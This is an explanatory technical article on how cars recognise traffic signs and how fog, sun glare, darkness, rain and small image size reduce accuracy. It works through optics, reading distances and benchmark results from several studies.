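# Traffic-sign recognition in fog, glare and partial occlusion, and how its performance thresholds are set

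## How a car reads a traffic sign and what counts as an error

Traffic-sign recognition is the task of finding the signs in a camera image (detection) and identifying each one (classification). Carmakers use it to show drivers the current speed limit and warn those who exceed it, and some cars also use the result to set their own speed. Developers of automated vehicles need it for stop signs, no-entry signs and all other signs a driver would obey. The camera usually sits behind the windscreen near the inside mirror (Menon, *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs*, 2026), and a trained image classifier identifies the signs. Classifiers make more mistakes when fog, a low sun, darkness or a branch makes a sign hard to see. How many mistakes are acceptable depends as much on what the car does with the result as on the classifier.

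### From camera frame to named sign

Engineers of the first systems wrote rules by hand for colour, shape and edges, which worked poorly when the light or viewpoint changed, according to Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) describes a speed-limit reader of that generation that found about 90 per cent of the signs and misread about 1 per cent. Neural networks trained on large collections of labelled images have since replaced these rules, though the order of the steps has changed less than the methods.

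As a car approaches a 30 km/h speed limit sign, its camera delivers many frames a second, and a detector searches each one and draws a rectangle around anything that looks like a sign. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) put the smallest signs at about 10 × 10 pixels from 200 m away. For this reason, their system, which the chipmaker Qualcomm developed, adds laser range measurements to the camera image. A tracker then links the rectangles from frame to frame so that the software treats them as one sign coming closer.

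Next the software crops the image to the rectangle, enlarges it to a standard size and passes it to the classifier. The classifier scores every class of sign it has learned, and the highest-scoring class becomes the reading. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a widely used test collection on which researchers have also tested people, has 43 classes, while the worldwide collection that Zhao and colleagues assembled has 454. Some designs use a single network to detect and classify signs, including the one in *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026).

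A car needs more than a sign's correct name to act on it. Lazar and colleagues add classifiers that estimate how much of the sign is hidden (in steps of 25 per cent), whether its face is readable, and whether it applies to the car. To judge whether it applies, the software compares the sign's position with the geometry of the lanes and discards signs that belong to a parallel road.

Readings from single frames are also unreliable, so most designs wait until several frames give the same reading. For temporary limits at roadworks, *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) requires the system to track a sign for at least 15 frames and read the same limit in at least 80 per cent of them. At an assumed rate of 30 frames a second, 15 frames take half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m.

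### When camera and map disagree

Speed-limit systems typically combine the camera's reading with a limit stored in a digital map, according to an industry guideline by van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard (2025), *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems*. Bad light and bad weather make the camera less reliable, while the map goes out of date and omits roadworks and electronic signs. The software therefore needs a rule for handling cases where the two sources give different limits.

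Some rules for choosing between possible signs use probabilities. *Multi-modal Speed Limit Assistants*, by Bahlmann, Pellkofer and colleagues, describes an early design that multiplies two numbers for each possible sign: how well the image fits that sign, and how likely that sign is given the map data for the road. In the paper's example, a car passes an 80 sign on a motorway. The digits are off-centre in the cropped image, and the camera alone gives 60 a score of 0.50 and 80 a score of 0.45. The map lists 80 for this stretch, so 80 gets a weight of 1 and 60 a weight of 0.7. The products are 0.45 for 80 and 0.35 for 60, so the system correctly chooses 80.

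The weights can also cause errors. Bahlmann and colleagues tuned theirs by hand and assumed that the true limit is never higher than the one in the map. That assumption is sensible for roadworks but wrong wherever an authority has raised a limit since the last update. Journalists at Auto.cz, in *Jak funguje čtení značek v autě* (How sign reading works in a car), found a similar problem on the Czech D3 motorway. A new Fiat and a new Audi ignored the 150 km/h limit there because their data dated from a time when no Czech road allowed more than 130. A development head at the supplier Valeo told the journalists that each carmaker decides whether its cars give more weight to the map or the camera. Two cars passing the same sign may therefore show different limits even if their cameras read it equally well.

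Weighting the camera against the map doesn't help if both are wrong in the same way. *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues, 2010) describes such a case. The test car had moved into an exit lane with a limit of 50, but the camera picked up the 80 sign meant for the main carriageway, and the map also gave 80 because the position fix was slightly off. The prototype found the correct limit by detecting the lane change from the road markings and accepting only limits lower than the current one while in an exit lane. It went back to the map when the last accepted reading was too old and no nearby road had a different limit that could cause confusion. The team tried these rules in only a handful of difficult situations, so the results show that the problem exists but not how often the rules fail.

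Some cars read speed limits with a camera and have no map, so if the camera misses a sign in fog, they have no second source for the limit. Mobileye, a supplier of camera systems, sells a camera-only speed assistant certified throughout the European Union. According to Mobileye's *ISA Overview*, the software infers from the image alone whether a sign applies to the car's lane and what type of road the car is on.

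### Informing a driver and driving the car

The effect of a reading depends on the function that uses it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which governs intelligent speed assistance in new cars, distinguishes an information function that displays the limit, a warning function that alerts a driver who exceeds it, and a control function that tries to hold the car at or below it. With the first two, a driver who can see the road decides whether to act on a misreading. Manufacturers rely on this judgment. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, for example, warns that the function may show the wrong limit or control the speed incorrectly, and leaves the driver responsible for obeying the limit.

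Mercedes-Benz lets its distance-keeping cruise control adopt the limit its sign assistant detects, so a misread sign can change the car's speed while the driver is still nominally in charge. In a fully automated car, nobody checks the reading. The Commission's rules allow speed assistance to switch off while an automated system controls the speed, so approval of speed assistance is poor evidence of how well the automated system reads signs.

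### Accuracy, precision, recall and confusion

Studies of sign recognition commonly report accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, which for cropped signs means the share given the correct name. Precision and recall are calculated for one class of sign at a time. Precision is the share of the car's reports that are correct, so it falls when the car reports signs that aren't there. Recall is the share of real signs that the car reports, so it falls when the car misses signs. If a car passes 100 stop signs and reports a stop sign 95 times, 90 times correctly, its precision is 90/95, or about 95 per cent, and its recall is 90/100, or 90 per cent.

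Of two models with the same accuracy, one can have higher precision and the other higher recall. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, the networks Vision Transformer and ShuffleNetV2 both have an accuracy of about 92 per cent. Averaged over the 454 classes, with rare and common classes weighted equally, Vision Transformer has a precision of 92 per cent and a recall of 85 per cent, while ShuffleNetV2 has a precision of 86 per cent and a recall of 88 per cent.

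The fourth measure, confusion between classes, records which signs the system mistakes for which others. A confusion matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each reading, and each cell gives the share of signs in that class that received that reading. The models in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) often confused the moped sign with the cycle sign, and read the warning for children as a warning for crossing cyclists. A system can misread one sign as another much more often than it makes the reverse error, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show this.

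All these rates depend on the scenes tested and the unit counted. Lazar and colleagues report a recall of 0.74 for tracked detections in scenes they selected for difficulty, which would mean that the system misses about a quarter of the signs. Across 221,068 driving sequences, they report an overall miss ratio, the share of real signs not detected, of 0.49 per cent. For safety, the natural unit is the encounter, meaning one car passing one sign. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, a camera takes more than a hundred pictures of a sign while the car closes from 100 m to 46 m, and a wrong reading in a few of them is harmless if the final one is right and arrives in time.

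### Why some errors are worse than others

A missed stop sign can send an automated car into a junction where crossing traffic has priority, and a later plausibility check can't catch the error because there is no reading to check. Misreading a 30 km/h sign as 80 permits a speed far above what the road authority considered safe, typically where people are on foot. Van der Laan and colleagues cite the European Transport Safety Council's estimate that a pedestrian is five times more likely to die in a collision at 50 km/h than at 30. Misreading 80 as 30 endangers following traffic if the car brakes by itself on a fast road. If the car only warns the driver, the same error causes unnecessary beeping, and drivers who hear too much of it switch the system off.

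A car can read a sign correctly and still apply the wrong limit when the sign is meant for another road. If the classifier reads "50" on a motorway exit sign, every measure in the previous section counts the reading as correct, even though the car slows down on the motorway. During the Auto.cz test drive, the system picked up a limit of 100 in a built-up area from a sticker on the back of a bus. Tests on cropped signs cannot reveal this kind of error, because someone has already selected the signs that matter.

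Researchers weight recognition errors to compare them. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) define the risk of an error as its probability times its severity. They found that one classifier often misread the 20 speed-limit sign as 70, which they rate as dangerous. It also often mistook the school-crossing sign for the cycle-crossing sign, which they consider fairly benign because both signs alert the driver.

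*Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023) instead uses a matrix that gives a cost for each pair of true sign and reading, with zero for a correct reading. Reading a speed-limit sign as a stop sign costs more than reading it as a roadworks sign. The costs come from estimates of fines and vehicle damage, but users can enter their own, so two engineers with different matrices can rank the same two classifiers differently.

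According to *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023), a system in doubt between two readings can rarely just choose the safer one, because most confusions between legal categories lead directly to a broken rule. The analysis found only two cases in which a conservative guess was acceptable.

### Reading distance

A correct reading that comes too late is also an error. The reading distance is the distance from the sign by which the system must have read it for the car to respond in time. For a stop sign it has two parts. During the reaction time t, between the reading and the first effect of the brakes, the car continues at speed v and covers v × t. It then slows at a constant deceleration a. Braking to a halt takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car covers v²/(2a). Together:

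d = v × t + v²/(2a)

A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 m each second. If it starts braking after an assumed delay of 1 s and slows at 3 m/s², which is firm but not an emergency stop, it travels 13.9 m during the delay and 32.2 m while braking. It must therefore have read the stop sign by the time it is about 46 m away. This distance depends on both assumptions, and braking at 2 m/s² raises it to 62 m. Speed has a larger effect because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 100 km/h, the original assumptions give 156 m.

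A sign's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance, so a sign that measures 10 pixels across at 200 m measures about 13 at 156 m and 43 at 46 m. A faster car must read the sign from farther away, and therefore from a smaller image, even without fog or glare. If the system also needs 15 agreeing frames at 30 frames a second, it must start reading about 7 m earlier at 50 km/h and 14 m earlier at 100 km/h.

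For a lower speed limit the car only has to slow down, so the braking term becomes (v² − u²)/(2a), where u is the new speed. Slowing from 80 to 30 km/h by the time the car reaches the sign takes 93 m under the same assumptions. Lazar and colleagues treat signs as relevant only within 100 m, which a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) covers in 3.3 seconds, and they consider this enough time to react to a change of limit. With a 1 s delay and 3 m/s² of braking, a car at that speed can slow to about 79 km/h within 100 m, but it needs 180 m to stop. Systems that only inform the driver have an easier task, and European law gives them until two seconds after the car has passed the sign.

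### Terms for conditions and limits

Robustness is how well recognition keeps its accuracy as viewing conditions get worse, which is different from accuracy in good conditions. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, was both more accurate than a standard network, ResNet50, and more robust, at least to small image size. When they tested only crops smaller than 30 × 30 pixels, CLIP's accuracy fell from 95.3 to 93.1 per cent, while ResNet50's fell from 92.6 to 87.7 per cent.

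The operational design domain is the set of conditions (roads, weather, light, speed) in which a driving function is meant to work. For example, a manufacturer might restrict a function to motorways in daylight. A safety requirement is what a system or component must achieve to keep a named hazard acceptably rare. If the hazard is a car entering a junction without stopping, the system might be required to read stop signs at 46 m or more in all but a stated share of encounters. That share is the permitted error rate, the largest proportion of encounters in which a safety-relevant misreading may occur without a warning.

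The tolerated range is the range of a condition within which the error rate must not exceed the permitted level. Fog is usually measured by visibility, the distance at which it reduces the contrast of a dark object against the horizon to 5 per cent. A tolerated range for fog might cover visibility of 100 m or more. If the car's operational design domain includes fog with 60 m of visibility, the manufacturer has to improve the recognition, slow the car down or narrow the domain.

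## What fog, low sun and darkness do to the image of a sign

A classifier distinguishes a 30 from an 80 by differences in brightness and colour between parts of the sign's face. Software can amplify these differences when bad viewing conditions weaken them, but it cannot recover them from a frame in which they have disappeared.

### Fog

Fog droplets scatter light out of the path between sign and camera, so less of the sign's own light arrives. They also scatter daylight from elsewhere into that path, and this airlight covers the scene with a pale veil. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, added artificial fog to clear street photographs with the standard model of both effects:

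observed light = sign's light × t + airlight × (1 − t)

In uniform fog, the share of the sign's light that reaches the camera is t = exp(−βd), where d is the distance and β, the attenuation coefficient, is larger in thicker fog. Visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to 5 per cent, which corresponds to t = 0.05, so it equals 2.996/β, or about 3/β. Fog officially begins when visibility falls below 1 km, so the lightest fog in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) has a β of 0.003 per metre.

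A car travelling at 50 km/h must have read the stop sign by the time it is 46 m away. In fog with a visibility of 100 m, β is 0.03 per metre, so t at that distance is exp(−1.38), or about 0.25. If the white letters have a brightness of 0.8 and the red face 0.2, on a scale where the airlight is 1, the camera records 0.95 for the letters and 0.80 for the face. The difference in brightness shrinks from 0.60 to 0.15, and the ratio falls from 4:1 to about 1.2:1. For human readers in bright surroundings, the U.S. Department of Transportation considers a ratio of 4:1 satisfactory.

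Given the airlight and t, the software can subtract the veil and divide by t to restore the original 0.8 and 0.2. Noise limits how well this works. The number of photons reaching a pixel varies randomly, and Treibitz and Schechner (2012) point out in *Resolution loss without imaging blur* that no camera can avoid the resulting photon noise. Its variance grows with the total light on the pixel, so airlight makes the image noisier as well as paler. Subtracting the veil removes its average brightness but not its noise, and dividing by 0.25 then makes that noise four times as large.

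At 46 m this hardly matters in daylight. With the noise values that Treibitz and Schechner give for a small 8-bit industrial camera, the difference in brightness between the sign's letters and its face is about 93 times the noise in clear air and 18 times the noise in the fog, so the image still contains the sign's information in weakened form. A classifier trained only on clear images may still fail, because its training data included no pale signs.

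Sakaridis and colleagues note that the model treats the fog as even and the airlight as constant across the scene, which is generally valid only by day. According to *SynFog* (2024), it also leaves out light that objects in the scene reflect into the fog. The 25 per cent figure is therefore a good estimate for even daytime fog, but values in real fog banks will vary around it.

### Small signs in low contrast

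The width of a sign in the image follows from simple geometry:

width in pixels = focal length × width of the sign / distance

Focal length is given here in pixels, as the focal length of the lens divided by the spacing of the pixels on the sensor. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a sign 0.75 m wide measures about 20 pixels across at 46 m. (Lazar and colleagues' figure of 10 pixels at 200 m implies a longer focal length, about 2,700 pixels for a sign of this width.) At 46 m, letters a third as high as the sign are 6 or 7 pixels high, with strokes about one pixel wide.

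The sign's image shrinks in inverse proportion to distance, while its contrast falls exponentially. The values below are for the same stop sign and visibility, and again use Treibitz and Schechner's noise values.

| Distance | Width of the sign | Contrast left | Step between letters and face, relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 m | 39 pixels | 50% | 38 |
| 46 m | 20 pixels | 25% | 18 |
| 93 m | 10 pixels | 6% | 4 |
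| 156 m | 6 pixels | 1% | 0.6 |

At 156 m, the distance a car needs to stop from 100 km/h, the step is smaller than the noise. Software can reduce noise by averaging neighbouring pixels, but a window larger than the detail blurs the detail away too. Treibitz and Schechner calculate that the best window improves the ratio of signal to noise by a factor of 1/sin(π/2m) for a detail m pixels wide. That factor is 6.4 for a detail of ten pixels, 2.6 for four pixels and 1, meaning no improvement, for a single pixel. Details that are both small and faint are therefore especially hard to recover, because they need averaging but are too small to benefit much from it. More elaborate filters do better than plain averaging, but they also lose small, faint details first.

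A car can therefore often detect a distant sign in fog before it can read it. The outline of the stop sign at 156 m is 6 pixels wide and gains a factor of almost 4 from averaging, while its letters gain nothing. Unreadable text matters less on a stop sign, which has a unique shape, than on speed-limit signs, which differ only in their digits. Letter size also matters in clear weather. *Traffic Sign Characteristics for Machine Vision Safety Benefits* (Kassing, Gibbons and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in photographs of American road signs taken from a moving car at distances of 60 to 150 m, daytime legibility improved with letter size up to about 30 cm and then levelled off.

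### Low sun

When the sun is low behind a sign, the face is in shade and receives light only from the sky and the road. A camera that sets its exposure for the bright scene records the face as nearly black. Backlighting darkens the letters and the background by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays at 4:1. Software can brighten the image, but the result is noisier than an image of a well-lit sign. With a sixteenth of the light, the difference between letters and background falls to a sixteenth but photon noise falls only to a quarter, so the signal-to-noise ratio drops to a quarter. In very dark areas, noise from the camera's electronics, which doesn't shrink with the light, hides fine detail.

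Sunlight also scatters inside the camera. *Veiling Glare in High Dynamic Range Imaging*, by Talvala, Adams and colleagues, traces this veiling glare to scattering in the lens elements and to reflections from the lens surfaces, the barrel and the sensor. The glare adds light across the whole image, which lowers contrast even far from the sun. The sun can cause it from outside the picture, although a lens hood usually blocks that light. In a car, the windscreen adds its own scattered light and a faint reflection of the dashboard. Lens coatings reduce reflections, but plastic and painted surfaces inside the camera can still cause glare, according to *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

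Glare adds light much as fog does, except that the amount doesn't depend on the sign's distance. Suppose the letters of a shaded stop sign have a brightness of 0.08 and its face has a brightness of 0.02, and glare adds 0.30 to both. The camera records 0.38 and 0.32, a ratio of 1.2:1, the same as in the fog example. In principle, software can subtract the 0.30 if it can estimate that amount.

Talvala and colleagues show when subtracting glare from an image stops working. If the glare on a pixel is 15 times as strong as the light from the object, the object accounts for a sixteenth of the recorded value. An 8-bit sensor has 256 brightness levels, so 16 are left for the object, and rounding removes any detail finer than one level. They also used measurements from a good consumer camera to simulate the range of brightness it could capture by combining several exposures. The range was nearly a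 million to one with a single point of light in view, but about 500 to one when a bright source filled half the view.

Saturation destroys information because each pixel has a maximum value. If the light from a sign's letters and the light from its face both exceed that maximum, the camera records the same number for both, and no processing of that frame can tell them apart. Methods that fill in saturated areas estimate them from the rest of the image, which may produce a plausible sky but can't reveal whether a digit was a 3 or an 8. High-dynamic-range cameras, which capture a wider range from dark to bright, saturate less often, though *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* warns that even they can be inadequate in many scenes. A shorter exposure of the same sign, or a frame taken a moment later from a different angle, may still contain the missing detail.

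Real glare mixes these effects. *GLARE* (Gray, Moraes and colleagues, 2022) presents 2,157 images of American signs in sun glare and describes four kinds of scene: a clear sun, a visible sun with bright clouds, a sun hidden by clouds that still cause glare, and interference due to the camera's settings. The images aren't labeled by kind, because many fit more than one, so researchers can't use the collection to separate the harm done by saturation from that done by scattered light. The images come from about 40 hours of dashcam video recorded around Orlando, Florida, of which only 18 minutes showed signs and glare together. Though rare in this footage, glare on signs tends to last for a whole stretch of road in one direction, where every sign stands against the same sun.

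### Darkness

At night most signs depend on the car's headlamps for light. Their faces are covered with retroreflective sheeting, a film of glass beads or tiny prisms that sends light back towards its source in a narrow cone. The camera sits above the headlamps, so it receives light from the edge of that cone. If it is 0.7 m higher, the angle at the sign between the lamps and the camera is 0.2 degrees at 200 m and 0.9 degrees at 46 m. As the car approaches, more light falls on the sign, but a smaller share of it returns to the camera.

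Low-beam headlamps point downwards, so a sign above the road receives less light than one beside it. A wet road reflects some of the beam upwards, and overhead signs are then 3.5 to 5 times as bright as on a dry road, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. For human readers, the department recommends a brightness of 34 to 102 candelas per square metre for the lettering under most conditions, with a minimum of 3.4 and a maximum of 340. A camera may therefore record signs whose brightness differs by a factor of a hundred on one drive. Brighter lettering can help people when other lamps compete with the sign. *Factors Affecting Sign Visibility, Conspicuity, and Legibility Review and Annotated Bibliography* summarises work by Allen, Dyer and colleagues, who gave a range of 70 to 340 candelas per square metre for lit highways or strong glare from oncoming headlamps.

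*Nighttime Driver Needs* (Clark, 2007) describes how manufacturers have made sheeting steadily brighter, which lets drivers read signs from farther away. But a very bright sign in a dark scene can be a problem for a camera. An automatic exposure that suits the dark road is too long for the sign, so the face saturates into a white patch and light spills over the digits. This makes the digits unreadable in that frame, whereas a shorter exposure would have kept them legible.

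When a sign is dim, the camera must either expose for longer, which causes motion blur, or amplify the weak signal together with its noise. At 30 frames a second, the exposure can't exceed a thirtieth of a second. With the 1,200-pixel focal length used above, the image of a sign 46 m ahead and 4 m to the side moves by about 1 pixel in that time if the car drives straight at 50 km/h, and by 2 pixels at 100 km/h. That is enough to soften strokes one pixel wide. If the car is turning at 10 degrees a second, the image moves by 7 pixels, about a third of the sign's width. Sharpening can partly undo a slight smear, but it can't recover the pattern when the smear is as long as a stroke plus the gap beside it, because the two blend evenly.

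In the road images of Kassing and colleagues, signs were hard to read at night-time light levels, as were roadside signs at highway speeds without a camera made for fast capture. Their test car carried GoPro action cameras, and they report unexpected problems with image quality at night. These results are better evidence of how long exposures affect images than of how well current car cameras perform.

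Fog at night needs a different model, because the airlight comes from individual lamps. *AutoWeather4D* (2026), a method for changing the weather in driving videos, adds up the light that fog scatters from each lamp, using a formula in which droplets scatter most light nearly straight ahead. With the formula's value for fog, scattering straight ahead is about 700 times as strong as scattering straight back. Oncoming headlamps and street lamps behind a sign therefore produce bright halos, whereas the car's own lamps produce a weaker veil for the same amount of light. Light from the car's own headlamps also has to cross the fog to the sign and back. With 100 m of visibility and a sign at 46 m, about 25 per cent survives each way, so only about 6 per cent returns directly.

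### Rain, snow and dirt

Falling rain and snow weaken contrast over distance, as fog does, and individual drops and flakes also appear as streaks or spots. A flake in front of a small sign can hide a digit in one frame, but it will have moved by the next. Snow that sticks to the sign remains in every frame and counts as partial occlusion. Dew on the sign face can disturb its retroreflection. Kassing and colleagues call for research on this effect because they met little bad weather on their own drives.

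Dirt and water on the windscreen or lens are so close to the camera that even a small drop can cover a whole sign. A 5 mm drop on glass 5 cm away spans the same angle as an object 4.6 m wide at 46 m. The drop is far out of focus and often doesn't block the view completely. Treibitz and Schechner describe a dirty window with the same equation as fog, except that t and the added light vary across the window instead of with distance. Software can therefore partly correct the effect of a thin film of dirt, but an opaque patch removes whatever lies behind it. A raindrop also bends light and mixes different parts of the scene in the same pixels. Dirt stays in one place in the image while a sign drifts outwards as the car approaches, so a sign hidden at 80 m may be clear at 50 m.

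Researchers often imitate these conditions with image effects instead of optics. Temel, Alshawi and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection*, used video-editing software to add rain, snow, haze, darkening, overexposure, noise, blur and a dirty lens to driving videos, each at five levels. They set the levels by eye, so that the mildest doesn't affect how well people can see the signs and the most severe makes small and distant signs almost invisible. They made the haze by combining a gradient, smoothing and changes of brightness and contrast, and positioned these by hand to suggest depth. Their haze levels therefore have no equivalent in metres of visibility, and an error rate at one of them can't by itself show how thick real fog can be before a car misses a stop sign.

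## How far accuracy falls in fog, glare, rain and darkness

To measure how bad conditions affect accuracy, some researchers film signs in real rain, darkness or glare, but they seldom have images of the same signs in good conditions for comparison. Others use software to degrade clear images, which allows an exact comparison but only simulates the conditions. The newest results come mostly from real images and older ones mostly from simulated images, and the two groups differ on which conditions reduce accuracy most.

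### Small signs

The largest recent test concerns small signs. Zhao and colleagues built TS-1M, a worldwide collection of 1.27 million cropped images, including copies altered with software, and 233,611 of the images are for testing. They labelled the test crops smaller than 30 × 30 pixels "low-clarity". With the 1,200-pixel focal length used above, a sign 0.75 m wide covers 30 pixels at 30 m. The stop sign that a car at 50 km/h must read from 46 m covers only 20, so it would count as low-clarity even on a clear day.

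The benchmark compares 19 models of three kinds. Supervised models learn from labelled images. Self-supervised models first learn from unlabelled images, for example by filling in masked parts, and vision-language models first learn from images paired with text. Zhao and colleagues then trained all 19 on traffic signs. Every model was less accurate on the small signs than on the whole test set, by 2.2 to 8.3 percentage points. The table shows nine of the models.

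| Model | Kind | Accuracy, all signs | Accuracy, small signs | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | supervised | 94.3% | 90.9% | 3.4 |
| ResNet50 | supervised | 92.6% | 87.7% | 4.9 |
| Vision Transformer | supervised | 92.4% | 86.2% | 6.2 |
| MoCoV3 | self-supervised | 93.9% | 90.1% | 3.7 |
| DINO | self-supervised | 91.9% | 83.9% | 8.0 |
| MAE | self-supervised | 91.6% | 83.3% | 8.3 |
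| CLIP | vision-language | 95.3% | 93.1% | 2.2 |
| BLIP | vision-language | 94.5% | 91.8% | 2.7 |
| LLaVA | vision-language | 94.1% | 89.3% | 4.8 |

These small falls in accuracy are large increases in errors. CLIP's error rate rises by almost half, from 4.7 per cent on the whole test set to 6.9 per cent on small signs, and MAE's doubles, from 8.4 to 16.7 per cent. Accuracy mostly depends on the common classes, so it understates how often models misread rare signs. When all classes count equally, LLaVA's recall drops from 87 to 75 per cent and ResNet50's from 86 to 78 per cent.

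Pretraining seems to matter more than network design. MAE, DINO, the supervised Vision Transformer and CLIP's image encoder all use the same design, yet their accuracy on small signs ranges from 83 to 93 per cent. Zhao and colleagues think that knowledge from text makes up for missing visual detail. CLIP and BLIP fit that explanation, but LLaVA also learned from text and does worse than ConvNeXt, which didn't. LLaVA's image network stayed fixed while the model learned the signs, which may have lowered its accuracy. These models are also harder to run in a car, because CLIP needs about ten times as many operations per image as ResNet50, and LLaVA about 1,500 times as many.

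The test is easier than recognizing signs on the road. A small crop in clear air keeps its full contrast, whereas a stop sign seen from 46 m in fog with 100 m of visibility loses three quarters of it, so errors should be more frequent in fog at the same distance. The split between training and test images may also inflate every model's score. It keeps each image together with its altered copies, but different frames of the same physical sign could still end up in both sets. TS-1M includes signs in rain, in fog, at night and against the light, but the benchmark has no separate scores for them.

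### Rain and night on an in-car computer

Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested a complete system that both finds and names signs. It runs on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer that costs about 400 dollars and is nominally more powerful than the chips that read signs in many production cars. They trained it on 41 classes of Indian signs photographed at night and in bad weather. To test it, they labelled every visible sign in 50,732 frames of video, except those too faint or small for anyone to make out.

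The study measures detection by mean average precision (mAP). A detector attaches a confidence to each sign it reports. Lowering the minimum confidence lets it report more signs, which raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over the classes, with 100 as a perfect score. In the version used here, a report counts only if the area its rectangle shares with the true one is at least half of the area the two cover together. Accuracy in this study is the share of all labelled signs, counted frame by frame, that the system both found and named correctly.

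| Video | mAP | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Typical sign width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy city at night | 73 | 75% | 75% | 72% | 115 pixels |
| Rain | 61 | 69% | 54% | 73% | 115 pixels |
| Rural road without street lights | 57 | 62% | 68% | 58% | 68 pixels |

(The widths are those of a square with the average area of the labelled signs.)

Rain and darkness caused different kinds of error. In rain the system found and named about as many signs as in the city, but far more of its reports were wrong. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the way the system combines several frames, because once it settles on a reading, right or wrong, it keeps that reading through frames spoiled by rain. On the unlit road it missed more signs. The researchers conclude that night-time systems need better detection more than better classification, because headlamps light the sign well enough to read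 once the software has found it.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison behind it is weak. Signs on the rural road had about a third of the area of those in the city, and small signs are harder to find in any light. The rain comparison is fairer because the signs were the same size, although the two videos show different streets and signs. Both comparisons also use a city at night as the baseline, so neither measures how much accuracy falls from daylight to darkness.

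The rural video may also show too few different signs to give a reliable score. Its 1,127 labels count a sign again in every frame where it appears. If each sign stayed in view for two to three seconds at 30 frames a second, the video shows fewer than 20 different signs, and a single difficult one could move the score by several points. The 62 per cent accuracy is measured per frame, so it does not mean that a car would miss 38 per cent of the signs it passes.

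The study also found that three earlier recognisers, which had scored between 90 and 94 mAP on still images from the same recordings, scored between 61 and 70 on the full videos. The makers of the still-image collection had removed frames with severe glare or motion blur, so scores on other benchmarks may be less trustworthy if their images were filtered in the same way. The ranking also changed, with LENS-Net falling from first place on still images, at 94, to 66 on video, behind YOLO-TS at 70. Even the video scores may be too high for unfamiliar roads, because the training images came from the same recordings and the systems had probably seen some of these signs before.

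Mishra and colleagues also tested the computer on a 55-minute night drive over 26 km of city and suburban road, at up to 71 km/h. They reported processing speed and temperature from this drive; the accuracy figures above come from recorded video. The live system processed 16 frames a second, about half its rate on recorded video. At top speed the car travelled about 4 m between searches for signs, and a few signs left the picture before the system had settled on a reading. Frame rate alone is a poor guide to how well a system performs. On recorded video the system ran fastest on the unlit road, where it was least accurate, because the scene had fewer signs and the detector missed some of them, so the classifier had fewer to process.

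### Sun glare

Gray and colleagues also used real images, collected in glare around Orlando, to test how much a detector's training data matters. They trained each of seven detectors three times: on LISA, an older collection of American signs without strong glare; on glare images and altered copies of them; and on both sets combined. They then tested the detectors on about 570 glare images kept out of training.

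Detectors trained without glare had an average mAP of 34.7. Training on glare images alone raised the average to 59.2, and training on both collections raised it to 67.9. All seven detectors improved at each step. YOLOX, one of the fast detectors suited to moving cars, rose from 17.0 without glare in its training to 60.7 with both collections, while TOOD rose from 57.4 to 73.6. With glare in the training set, the gap between the best and worst detectors shrank from 40 points to 13.

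On a stricter score, which also rewards rectangles that fit the sign tightly, the averages were 19.4 after training without glare images and 39.6 after training with glare images only. The paper reports an average of 42.3 for the combined training, but the seven results in its table average 45.3. The order of the three training sets is the same with either figure.

The 34.7 can't be attributed to glare alone, because the experiment includes no test on Orlando signs without glare. LISA's images were taken in California with different cameras, and some are greyscale, so a detector trained on them might also do poorly in Orlando on a cloudy day. The detectors trained on glare images had the advantage of training on images from the same cameras and roads, and in some cases of the same signs. About half of the sign types appear in only one video. To cover such types, Gray and colleagues moved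 late frames from a video into the test set, so earlier frames of the same signs could remain in training.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that accuracy in clear conditions doesn't carry over to glare. Gray and colleagues trained one detector, YOLOv8, from random weights and again after pretraining on a large collection of everyday photographs. Pretraining raised the detector's mAP on test images with glare by 3 points when it was then trained on glare images, but lowered it by 2.4 points when it was then trained on LISA. They suggest that pretraining helped the detector fit whatever images came next, which is a disadvantage when those images contain no glare.

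### Clean signs with added weather

Before these collections existed, the main evidence came from clear video with bad conditions added by software. In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 clean crops from Belgian roads, covering 14 types of sign. They tested them on 3,334 other crops, each shown in 12 conditions at five levels of severity, for a total of 200,040 images. Because the same signs appear in every condition, any difference in accuracy between conditions must come from the conditions themselves. The Indian videos and the glare images lack this control.

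Six of the seven classifiers used grey values, colours or edge directions in the image, and the seventh was a small four-layer neural network. The mildest level of video decoding error, which shifts parts of the picture out of place, reduced every method's accuracy by at least 30 per cent, and the most severe level reduced it by at least 46 per cent. Out-of-focus blur, general blur and overexposure each reduced every method's accuracy by at least 27 per cent at the most severe level. Accuracy fell gradually as blur increased. For the neural network and several other methods, most of the loss from rain occurred at the mildest level, since even then drops covered the whole scene.

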